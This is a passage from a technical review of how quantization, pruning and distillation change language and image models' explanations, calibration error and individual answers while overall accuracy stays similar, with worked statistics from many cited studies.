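Later work removed the explainer's noise from the comparison. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output score back through its layers to the words and always gives the same result for a given model and text. They trained a French language model with different random seeds to separate news from opinion articles. They compared only models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, on texts where those models agreed. The explanations still differed between models, so the variation came from training. A simpler model based on hand-chosen text features gave the same explanation each time it was trained, but it was less accurate.

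Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, extended this to several tasks, with 200 trained models for each. They measured how well one model's explanation correlated with the average explanation of the others, where 1 means full agreement and random explanations score around 0. In the simplest task, the models had to tell ten-word sentences containing "John" from the same sentences with "James", and their explanations agreed nearly perfectly. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, agreement for that class fell to about 0.7, although the models were perfectly accurate on both tasks.

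They also found a significant difference between two realistic tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and sorting French press articles into news and opinion. They think the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary explains the difference. A baseline measured on one task may therefore be wrong for another, or even for another class within the same task.

Whether retraining the model or rerunning the explainer changes explanations more also depends on the data. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, retraining generally changed SHAP explanations more on the two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records each, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two with about 45,000. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five retrained models with five explainer runs on data from several courses, and retraining changed feature importance far more.

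Agreement can fall further when the type of model changes. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models that gave the same predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP attributions was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the disagreement was concentrated between types, such as decision trees and linear models. In one example, both models rated a defendant high-risk, but one gave the most weight to prior convictions and the other to age. This suggests explanations change more when a distilled student has a different architecture from its teacher. However, BERT and DistilBERT are much more alike than a set of decision trees and a linear model, so the 35.4% figure does not apply to them.

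### Different explainers on the same model

An explanation also depends on which method produced it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 said they often encountered disagreements between methods. The researchers then applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to the same models. They ran the sampling methods until the explanations settled or with far more samples than earlier work recommended, so random noise should account for little of what they found.

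One comparison of explanation methods used a network that sorts news text by topic. It covered the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of methods put the same word at the same rank less than 10% of the time. Agreement was higher when order was ignored. For example, plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

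Chance matters more in Krishna and colleagues' test on the COMPAS data, where they compared the top five of only seven features. Two random lists of five from seven share about 3.6 features on average, or 71% of each list, and always share at least three. The researchers report somewhat higher scores for shared features than for most of their other measures on this data, but much of that difference may reflect how few features there were.

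On images, the methods' agreement depended on whether they treated patches or individual pixels as features. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored patches and shared 95% of their top features. The pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. But some of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) argues that if preferences for certain words or positions came only from the model, all methods would show the same preferences on the same model, and they do not. Anyone comparing an original model with a compressed one should use the same method on both, then repeat the comparison with another method, since gradients can change a lot while SHAP values barely change.

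### Sampling error in ECE

The accuracy in each ECE bin is only an estimate. Suppose a model gives 50 predictions a confidence of 80% and is right 80% of the time in the long run. Its accuracy on these 50 has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

The average distance from the true accuracy is about 0.8 times that, or 4.5 percentage points. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. With ten such bins, or 500 items, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.045 on average. Four times as many items would halve this error. With 40,000 pairs, the size of the Quora test set, and ten equal bins of this kind, the error would be only about 0.005.

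Sampling error inflates ECE most when a model is well calibrated. If the model's confidence in the same bins were 90%, its true ECE would be 0.10 and its measured ECE would average about 0.102. The true difference of 0.10 between these two models would therefore be measured as about 0.057. An experiment with 500 items could badly understate how much compression had harmed the calibration of a well-calibrated original.

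Binning can also hide calibration errors. If half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.95, and the other half have the reverse, the averages match and the bin contributes nothing to ECE, even though the confidence of every prediction is off by ten percentage points. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) analyses this "binning bias" separately from the "statistical bias" that comes from limited data. Narrower bins reduce binning bias but increase statistical bias, because each bin has fewer items.

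*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) studied the trade-off on simulated data, where the true calibration error is known. The number of bins that gave the lowest bias grew with the sample size. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that the bias of a version of ECE that squares the gaps becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins is small relative to the number of items. *V-ECE* (2026) uses a fitted correction to the model's confidence instead of bins. With absolute gaps, it is biased only where the correction goes in the wrong direction, for example by lowering confidence that is already too low.

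Retraining changes ECE too. *MVC-Bench* (2026) used three seeds to train each of several medical models that process images and text. The standard deviation of ECE was between 0.25 and 0.49 percentage points for the steadier models, but 1.45 and 2.49 for two others. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained four language models to be better calibrated, again with three seeds. Two had a standard deviation of at most 0.2 percentage points, and the other two varied more. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of this variation. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

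### Controls for a fair comparison

A sound experiment starts by rerunning the explainer several times on the original model, with the same inputs and settings it will use for the compressed one. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs and includes random attributions as a reference. Where possible, both models should also get the same random samples, so that sampling accounts for less of the difference between their explanations. Setting the same seed may not be enough, since Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's seed does not control all of its randomness. A deterministic explainer avoids the problem. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP always gives the same explanation for a given logistic regression model, so any variation must come from the models.

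Retrained copies of the original provide a different baseline. Suppose repeated explanations of the original have an average Jaccard score of 0.85, while the score is 0.65 between the original and its retrained copies and 0.70 between the original and a compressed model. Compression has then changed the explanations, because 0.70 is below 0.85, but less than retraining does. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much people have built that relies on this particular original.

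When a model is quantized or pruned without further training, rerunning the explainer is enough to show whether anything changed. Distillation involves training with its own random choices, so the experiment should include several students because one may not represent the others. Training extra copies of a large language model may cost too much. Without those copies, researchers can still show that compression changed the explanations, but not whether the change is large compared with the effect of retraining.

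The comparison also needs confidence intervals. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculates the difference between the two models, and does this many times. Each draw should keep both models' results for an input together, because the models tend to do badly on the same inputs. The bootstrap should also draw inputs rather than pairs of explainer runs, since the ten pairs from five runs are not independent.

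ECE needs more care because sampling error inflates it, and a bootstrap repeats that sampling. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) corrects for much of this bias before calculating an interval, but for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. When only the ordinary ECE is available, both models should at least be scored on the same items with the same bins, and it helps to repeat the calculation with a different number of bins.

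## Answers that change while the score stays the same

Two models with the same accuracy can disagree on any share of the test items from zero up to twice their error rate. Researchers measure this disagreement by running the original and the compressed model on the same items and comparing the answers one by one. Some compressed models change almost no answers, while others with nearly the same score as the original change more than one in ten.

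### Images that pruning affects most

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for images that pruned networks consistently classify differently from unpruned ones. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 more at each of several pruning levels, removing weights gradually during training. For each image, they compared the label the unpruned networks chose most often with the label the pruned networks chose most often. If the two differed, they called the image a pruning-identified exemplar, or PIE. Using the most common label keeps a mistake peculiar to one training run from making an image a PIE.

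They also tested whether each class of image gained or lost accuracy relative to the overall change. These are some of their results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images:

| Compression | Accuracy (%) | PIEs | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46 | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 3,073 | 372 |
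| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 5,136 | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65 | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46 | 2,093 | 119 |

The 16-bit row suggests that many PIEs have little to do with compression. Rounding to 16 bits should barely affect a network's outputs, yet it produced more PIEs than removing 30% of the weights did. On a hard image, the most common label can probably differ between two sets of 30 networks even without compression. If so, roughly 2,000 PIEs would appear without compression, and the effect of pruning only becomes clear at 70% and 90%. Similarly, a test at the 5% level flags about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, close to the 58 flagged for 16-bit weights and the 68 for light pruning.

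Heavier pruning clearly affected some classes more than others. Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by 0.8 points. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the average loss among the classes that lost was much larger than the average gain among those that gained.

### Flips in language models

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed copies of themselves, so differences between training runs could not affect the results. They counted flips, meaning answers that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points, but flips often exceeded 5% and reached 13.6%. Only the scheme that stored the weights at 8 bits and kept the values passing through the network at 16 bits caused almost no flips.

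This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised the count by 19% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, and by 43% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions with four options.

Harder tests produced more flips. With one 4-bit scheme, 8–16% of answers flipped on MMLU, compared with 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical knowledge. Larger models usually had fewer flips, but even the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 had 3–8% at 4 bits. Pruning also caused flips. When Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of a smaller Llama 2 model one by one, flips rose almost in a straight line, even before accuracy changed.

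### Why the gains nearly cancel the losses

It seems odd that random rounding errors should correct about as many answers as they spoil, because a model usually has more correct answers to lose than incorrect ones to fix. Also, if a wrong answer to a four-option question changes at random, it has only a one-in-three chance of becoming correct.

Dutta and colleagues explain this using the top margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. Small rounding errors can change an answer only when the margin is narrow, and wrong answers tend to have narrower margins. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 for correct answers and 0.434 for incorrect ones. After 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of the model's correct answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect answers.

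Suppose a model with these rates gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. About 30 correct answers and 53 incorrect ones change. If a third of the 53 become correct, the model gains 18 correct answers and loses 30. That makes 48 flips, or 4.8% of the questions, but accuracy falls by only 1.2 points.

For the gains to cancel the losses, 30 of the 53 would have to move to the right option, which is well over a third. This is possible because a changed answer usually goes to the model's second choice, which is correct more often than a random pick. The margin therefore explains why the net loss is small, but whether it is zero also depends on how often the model's second choices are correct.

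### When the model has to write its answer

Flips were far more common when the model had to work through a problem in several steps. With one family of 8-bit and 4-bit schemes, 12–30% of answers flipped on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 2–4% on TriviaQA, which asks for short facts. TriviaQA was also easier for these models, but the number of steps probably matters too. If compression had a 2% chance of changing the result of each step, a ten-step solution would change about 18% of the time.

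Dutta and colleagues tested whether flips go along with worse writing using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored each model's replies out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 under the six quantization schemes. For the larger models, more flips on MMLU were associated with a larger drop in MT-Bench score.

However, the scores are noisy. Llama 2 13B rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under one 8-bit scheme, and the researchers attribute such rises in the smaller models to noise in GPT-4's judgments. The 70B model's losses were between 0.2 and 0.6, so noise could explain part of them too. All six comparisons also use the same score for the original, and if that score was high by chance, every compressed version would look worse.

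The researchers also read the 70B model's replies and judged the quantized versions significantly worse. For example, when asked for only books published after 1980, the 4-bit version included one from 1954. They acknowledge that their judgment was subjective, and call flips "only a warning" that a quantized model behaves differently from the original. The flips are well established, but the evidence that they signal worse writing is weaker.

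### Correctness agreement from 8 bits to 2

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, tested four models of 3 to 8 billion weights at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. They measured correctness agreement, the share of items that both the original and the quantized model get right. This share is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on accuracy. It is 0.6 for two identical models with 60% accuracy, but it can also be 0.6 for two models with 80% accuracy that never get the same item wrong.

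With both accuracies known, it converts into flips:

flips = original's accuracy + compressed model's accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement

On ARC, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B answered 80.8% correctly before compression and 71.0% at 6 bits. Both versions were right on 68.2% of the questions (the correctness agreement), so the flip rate, the share that only one version got right, is 15.4%. Rababah and colleagues give 31.8% because they subtract the correctness agreement from 100%, which also counts the 16.4% of questions that both versions got wrong.

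The same conversion for Llama-3.2-3B on ARC, where the original's accuracy was 0.741, gives:

| Precision | Accuracy | Correctness agreement | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.628 | 0.573 | 22.3% |
| 4 bits | 0.620 | 0.573 | 21.5% |
| 3 bits | 0.604 | 0.552 | 24.1% |
| 2 bits | 0.542 | 0.502 | 27.9% |

(The 4-bit row uses the newer of the two 4-bit formats they tested.)

Strangely, nearly all the change appears at 8 bits, where rounding errors are smallest, and going down to 4 bits adds nothing. Another model, Vicuna-7B, improved from 59.4% to 69.9% at 8 bits, which is just as hard to attribute to rounding. The original and quantized models may have run with different software or settings, in which case much of the 22% is not an effect of quantization. Comparisons among the quantized versions are safer, and they show the clearest drop at 2 bits.

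The other two benchmarks had very different flip rates, although compression changed accuracy little on both. On HellaSwag, Mistral-7B scored 45.7% before compression and 47.6% at 6 bits, and 6.1% of its answers flipped, within the range Dutta and colleagues found. On Winogrande, where each question has two options, Vicuna-7B scored 52% both before compression and at 6 bits, yet 45% of its answers flipped. Two models guessing at random would differ in correctness on 50% of such questions. Most of these flips are therefore probably one guess replacing another, which makes them weak evidence of lost knowledge.

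### Parity on some benchmarks but not others

Compression can also preserve one ability while damaging another. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared seven compression techniques (two for pruning, three for quantization and two for distillation) on more than 40 datasets. They expressed each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's and didn't compare individual answers.

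In these tests, compression lowered reasoning scores much more than knowledge scores, especially with pruning and distillation. The knowledge score covers multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC, while the reasoning score covers mathematics problems and hard science questions. When a pruning method called Wanda removed half the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model kept 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. A distilled model with half the original's layers kept 92% of the knowledge score and 47% of the reasoning score.

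Quantization did less damage, but the amount depended on the model. GPTQ, a 4-bit method, kept 99.9% of LLaMA's knowledge score but 81% of its reasoning score. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it kept about 99% of both. A team that checked only MMLU and ARC would have missed this difference.

The researchers also scored what they call reliability. They took its six parts and their definitions from an earlier benchmark, TrustLLM:

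| Part | What the tests cover |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | misinformation from the model's own knowledge or from supplied text, hallucination, sycophancy |
| Safety | resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests, needless refusal of harmless ones |
| Fairness | stereotypes, disparagement, biased preferences |
| Robustness | noisy inputs, inputs unlike the training data |
| Privacy | handling of sensitive requests, leaks of private data |
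| Ethics | moral judgments, choice of moral actions, awareness of the model's own role and abilities |

These tests use 30 datasets, including HaluEval for hallucination, StereoSet for stereotypes, Do-Not-Answer for harmful requests, ConfAIde for privacy and MoralChoice for ethics. None of the listed parts measures calibration or whether explanations are faithful, so a good reliability score here does not mean a model's confidence can be trusted.

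Across 17 combinations of model and compression setting, truthfulness, robustness and ethics mostly rose and fell with performance (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90). Safety did not (−0.04), and the correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) were not significant. With only 17 combinations, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate link for fairness and privacy remains possible. AWQ, a 4-bit method, kept 99.8% of LLaMA's knowledge score but only 68% of its fairness score. Wanda at 50% ruined the model's mathematics but left its safety score at 101% of the original's.

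### Which methods stay closest to the original

Mason-Williams (2024), in *Neural Network Compression*, compared compression methods by how far the compressed model's outputs were from the original's. Quantized and pruned models stayed close, but distilled models were about as far from their teachers as independently trained models are from each other. He concluded that distillation is better understood as a way to improve training than as a form of compression.

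Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that student models often fail to copy their teachers. They distinguished fidelity, how well the student matches the teacher's predictions, from generalization, how well it does on new data. They measured fidelity by counting how often the two chose the same answer.

Counting how often a student agrees with its teacher requires a control, because two accurate models often agree even if neither learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues trained a second student in the same way, but from an independent teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, the agreement comes from the models' accuracy, and the first student has learned nothing specific to its teacher.

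Distillation worked as intended in an easy case. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 images of handwritten digits, with an accuracy of about 85%. A student of the same design, trained on the teacher's outputs for hundreds of thousands of images, matched the teacher's answers on more than 99% of test images, so it had learned the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers.

In a harder case, with a larger network and photographs from 100 classes, the student's agreement with its teacher stayed far below 99%. The two had exactly the same design, so lack of capacity can't explain the gap. When the student trained on relatively few images, it was more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only if it doesn't copy the teacher exactly. Adding artificial training images raised its agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. The researchers found similar gaps with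 other networks and in a text task. They identify the difficulty of training as a key reason, because students often fail to match the teacher even on the images they train on.

The result means that a distilled student can be a better classifier but a worse substitute for its teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found only a weak correlation between student language models' performance and their agreement with their teachers.

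Later work softens the claim that students are no closer to their teachers than unrelated models are. Mason-Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation*, found that students were measurably closer to their teachers than controls were in two of three network designs, though less so than expected. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when students do resemble their teachers, the agreement is often disproportionately on the teacher's wrong answers. Students that start from their teacher's weights, as DistilBERT did, may also stay closer than those that start from random weights.

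The results broadly support the guess that quantized models stay closest to the original and distilled models can differ most, but the severity of compression also matters. Hooker and colleagues found far more PIEs at 90% pruning than at 50%. 8-bit quantization doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. When Dutta and colleagues applied an 8-bit scheme called SmoothQuant to the model Yi-34B, 36% of its correct answers on MMLU changed, compared with under 2% for another 8-bit scheme.

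### Data unlike the training data

Deployed models often receive data that differs from the benchmark. In *Towards Understanding Model Quantization for Reliable Deep Neural Network Deployment*, Hu, Guo and colleagues tested whether quantized models disagree more with their originals on such data. They quantized eight networks to 8 and 16 bits with Google and Apple software for running models on phones. The test data included digits and photographs with added fog, blur or noise, wildlife photographs from new cameras, and reviews from new websites. They counted every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

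One small digit classifier and its 8-bit version disagreed on 14 of 10,000 ordinary images. With fog added, they disagreed on 542, although accuracy changed by only 0.78 points. Disagreements probably increased because fog lowers the network's confidence, so rounding errors can change more of its answers.

In 241 of 294 comparisons, the altered data produced more disagreements than the ordinary data. But these are raw counts, and the test sets were not all the same size. For one wildlife classifier, the researchers report 14,279 disagreements on photographs from new cameras, but the ordinary test set held only 8,154 photographs. Among the exceptions to the pattern, one photograph classifier and its 8-bit version disagreed on 456 images in the ordinary test set and on fewer in 18 of the 19 sets of altered images.

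Equal accuracy did not mean identical answers on unfamiliar data either. A 16-bit version of the same wildlife classifier gave 216 answers that differed from the original's on the new cameras' photographs, although its accuracy was unchanged.

### Are flips only near-ties?

If a model gives one option a probability of 41% and another 40%, rounding errors might reverse their order and flip the answer. The new answer is about as likely to be right as the old one, so if all flips were like this, they would hardly affect accuracy.

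Many flips do occur on images with low confidence. Hu and colleagues studied a photograph classifier with ten classes. They compared 536 ordinary test images on which at least one quantized version disagreed with the original to 500 images on which all versions agreed. Confidence was at least 80% for 92% of the images with agreement, but for only 21% of those with disagreement. Scaled up to the full test set of 10,000 images, these figures imply that disagreements occurred on roughly 37% of the images below 80% confidence and about 1% of those above it.

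Some ties also reflect ambiguity in the data. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs. The participants found several objects in 59% of the PIEs, compared with 40% of the other images. If a photograph contains both a canoe and a paddle, switching from one label to the other is harmless. Participants also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the PIEs, compared with 9% of the other images.

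But 110 of the 536 disagreements involved a confidence of 80% or more. At that level, the second choice has a probability of at most 20%, so these were not near-ties. They are rare among confident answers, but they matter most to people who check only uncertain answers, such as a doctor who accepts any diagnosis with at least 80% confidence without reviewing it.

A near-tie for the model can also be an easy question for a person. Participants in Hooker and colleagues' study judged that 44% of the PIEs required fine distinctions, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. An expert could often make such a distinction, and only one of the two answers would be right. Unpruned networks got 40% of the PIEs right, compared with 77% of all test images. A flip on such an image may not change average accuracy, but it changes whether that answer is correct.

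Near-ties are therefore mostly harmless when the answers don't depend on each other, mistakes are about equally serious, the data resembles the benchmark and nobody needs the new model to repeat the old one's decisions. They matter more when one answer affects the next, as in a mathematics solution, or when the losses are mainly in certain classes. They also matter to a borderline loan applicant, whose application may succeed with one model and fail with the other even if both are equally accurate.

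Most disagreements have small margins, so a team can often predict where they will occur. In most of Hu and colleagues' tests, the margin alone separated disagreements from other inputs well. The researchers also tried to remove the disagreements by training the original model further on the inputs that had caused them and quantizing it again, but new disagreements appeared on other inputs and the total did not fall.

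## Where image classifiers look before and after compression

Researchers can conveniently check heat maps from methods such as Grad-CAM on photographs. In some image collections, people have outlined the objects by hand, so researchers can see whether the hottest point lies on a bus, for example, or on the road beside it.

### Right answers with misplaced heat maps

Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, ran this check on VGG16, a standard image network. They trained it on 5,717 photographs from Pascal VOC 2012, each of which may contain several kinds of object, and made three smaller versions. For one, they removed 97% of the individual weights over 16 rounds of pruning and retraining. For another, they removed whole channels in a single step. The third was a distilled student with one eighth as many channels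 per layer.

They then computed Grad-CAM maps for photographs with hand-drawn object outlines and counted how often the hottest point fell inside the object. For each network, they used only the photographs it classified correctly. The last two columns of the table show results with an extra training term, described below.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Accuracy score | Peaks inside the object | Accuracy score with extra term | Peaks inside with extra term |
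|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.22 | 91.83 | 80.21% | – | – |
| Weights pruned | 0.53 | 87.42 | 75.43% | 89.96 | 79.25% |
| Channels pruned | 3.27 | 83.76 | 75.29% | 89.07 | 81.08% |
| Distilled | 0.29 | 76.91 | 67.26% | 80.86 | 79.12% |

The accuracy score is mean average precision, which is high when a network ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't. All three compressed networks scored well below the original, so this did not test networks of equal accuracy. Park and colleagues write that explanations can break down "even with matched performance", but the networks matched in their answers to individual photographs, not in overall accuracy.

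Each network's peaks also come from a different set of photographs. The distilled network probably classified mostly the easier ones correctly. If so, its share of peaks inside the object might have been even lower on the photographs the original classified correctly.

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with three attribution methods other than Grad-CAM, and the share of peaks inside the object also fell after distillation with all three. With layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, it fell from 65.48% to 53.43%.

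Comparing a heat map with the outlines checks whether it is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. If a compressed network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heat map should highlight the water. The results therefore suggest that the compressed networks either relied more on the background or had less faithful heat maps, but the peaks alone can't show which.

### Training the heat maps to match

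Park and colleagues then added a term to the training of the compressed networks that penalises differences between their heat maps and the original's. In a simplified form, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = ordinary loss + β × ‖ M′ / ‖M′‖ − M / ‖M‖ ‖

where M is the original's heat map, M′ is the compressed network's, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared values. The constant β sets how much the heat maps count compared with the ordinary loss. Dividing each map by its own size means that only its pattern matters.

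For example, if the original network's heat map has four cells with values (3, 4, 0, 0), dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). A compressed network with values (6, 8, 0, 0) gets no penalty because the pattern is the same. One with values (0, 4, 3, 0) has moved heat from the first cell to the third, so the distance is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85.

The maps in this term are computed as in Grad-CAM, from the last convolutional layer and for the original's top prediction. In the version shown in the table, training also leaves out randomly selected map channels at each step to discourage superficial copying. The distilled network's share of peaks inside the object rose from 67.26% to 79.12%, almost the original's 80.21%, although it still had only about one fiftieth as many weights as the original.

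The misplaced peaks were not an unavoidable result of small size, because a network of exactly the same size put its peaks in nearly the right places once it was trained to. This is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' explanation that lack of space forces a compressed network to use shortcuts.

Misplaced peaks were not an inevitable result of lower accuracy either. A distilled network with half the original's channels, trained without the extra term, had an accuracy score of 83.75 and 72.01% of its peaks inside the object. The much smaller network trained with the term had a lower accuracy score, 80.86, but a larger share of its peaks inside the object.

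Differences in training may explain part of the initial fall. The original VGG16 started from weights trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, while the distilled students started from random weights. The pruned networks inherited the original's weights, and their peaks moved less. Matching the heat maps may have passed on some of what the original had learned from ImageNet, which would also explain why the matching raised accuracy.

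Evaluating a network on the same kind of heat map it was trained on is a weak test, because a network can learn to display a chosen map. Researchers showed this by training classifiers to produce explanations shaped like the number 42. However, results also improved under other attribution methods, though less completely. With Excitation Backprop, the share of peaks inside the object was 74.80% for the original network, 66.31% for the ordinary distilled network and 71.24% for the one trained with the extra term. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the share recovered to 64.08%, close to the original network's 65.48%.

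Park and colleagues also removed from the training images the pixels that ranked highest in the attribution maps, then trained a separate classifier on what was left. Using maps from a student trained with the extra term to choose the pixels lowered this classifier's performance about as much as using the original model's maps. This shows that the pixels are informative about the objects, but the student itself might still use other pixels. The later *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (2025) also guides the student with attribution maps, but computes them with Integrated Gradients.

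### A case of nearly equal accuracy

In the appendix of the same paper, Park and colleagues tested a compressed model whose accuracy was much closer to the original's. They removed 60% of the weights of a network trained on ImageNet and retrained it briefly. Its accuracy was 73.31%, against 73.37% for the original. The share of peaks inside the object also hardly changed, falling from 91.90% to 91.21%.

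Another measure fell more clearly, from 81.64% for the original network to 76.01% for the pruned one. It estimates how often a randomly chosen pixel inside the object is hotter on the heat map than one outside it. Matching the heat maps brought the measure back to 80.88% without changing accuracy much.

Yet the two networks' maps were very similar overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.975, where 1 means an identical pattern. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the hottest cells, while the other measure also counts how the faint ones rank, so most of the change was probably in the faint parts of the maps.

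These figures include photographs that the networks got wrong, because the outlined images had no usable class labels. Park and colleagues also suspect that ImageNet is an easy test of location, since most of its photographs have one main object in the centre. Even so, at nearly equal accuracy, pruning affected the heat maps much less than the Pascal VOC figures suggest.

### Counting recognisable units

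A year earlier, pruning had seemed harmless by a different measure. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) counted how many of a network's units respond to something people can name, such as a colour, a texture or a kind of object. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer and produces one feature map.

Their method, network dissection, marks the places where a unit's response is among its highest 0.5% and compares them with areas that people have labelled in a large set of pictures. A unit counts as recognising a concept if the overlap between its marked area and the concept's labelled area is more than 5% of the total area the two cover. This threshold is lenient. Two 100-pixel areas that share only 10 pixels pass it, because 10 is 5.3% of the 190 pixels they cover together.

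Frankle and Bau repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained again. Accuracy matched the original's, and the number of recognisable units (out of 2,048) held steady, until only 16.8% of the weights were left. The number of recognisable units declined with further pruning. Frankle and Bau concluded that weights unnecessary for accuracy are also unnecessary for interpretability, which they measured by this count.

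But the count can stay steady even when many units change. When pruning had removed 89% of the weights and accuracy had fallen by about a percentage point, nearly 80% of the originally recognisable units were still recognisable. About 70% of those responded to the same concept as before, so about 56% of the original units (0.8 × 0.7) had kept their concept. Some of this change may come from retraining rather than pruning, because the study has no comparison with an unpruned network retrained from the same early weights.

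In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) looked at which features mattered for each class. They pruned one network that identifies bird species and another that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, removing 10% of the remaining weights at a time. At each stage, they trained simple classifiers to detect named features, such as a grey breast, from the network's internal vectors. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the class from those features, and listed the three features with the largest weights in the formula.

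These lists changed quickly. In a table of ten bird species, nine kept two of their top three features after the first 10% of weights was removed, and one kept only one. Lists chosen at random from the 108 features would overlap much less. But many features nearly duplicate each other, such as a grey breast and grey underparts, so small changes could easily swap them. As with words in a film review, a change in the top three may not mean that the network relies on anything very different.

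After heavier pruning, the feature lists are harder to trust. When the bird network had about 28% of its weights left, its accuracy had fallen from 84.8% to 48%, while the formula's had fallen from 75.7% to 66%. The formula was now much more accurate than the network it was supposed to explain, so it can't have followed the network's decisions closely. Ghosh and Batmanghelich also report that Grad-CAM maps spread from the bird to the background, but they compared the maps only by eye. Because the network lost so much accuracy, neither result is much evidence about compressed models that are as accurate as their originals.

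### Why the two kinds of measure can disagree

A count of recognisable units shows what a network can detect, but not how it uses those detections to reach a particular answer. Grad-CAM depends on both, because it weights each unit's feature map by its effect on the predicted class.

Suppose a network has one unit that responds to a bird's body and another that responds to water, each with a strength of 1. If their weights for the class "pelican" are 0.9 and 0.1, the heat map is hottest on the bird. If pruning changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the hottest point moves to the water. Both units still respond to the same things, so the number of units with recognisable concepts is still two. Conversely, two units that respond to different parts of the bird could lose their recognisable concepts while the hottest point stays on its body.

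Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, found a similar disagreement within a single set of networks. They pruned and retrained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on photographs from ten classes. Accuracy was 84.15% before pruning and 83.99% after they removed 70% of the weights. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy more sharply in the heavily pruned networks than in the original, which suggests that the explanations became more faithful.

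For the class "parachute", Suwal and colleagues also sorted the network's responses to image patches into recurring patterns. In the original network, the most important pattern was bright canopies against a blue sky. From 30% pruning onwards, the patterns increasingly mixed canopies with unrelated textures and water. By this measure, the network had become harder to understand even though its heat maps had become more faithful. They judged the patterns by eye and for one class, so the decline is less certain than the match in accuracy.

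### Five networks at 8 and 4 bits

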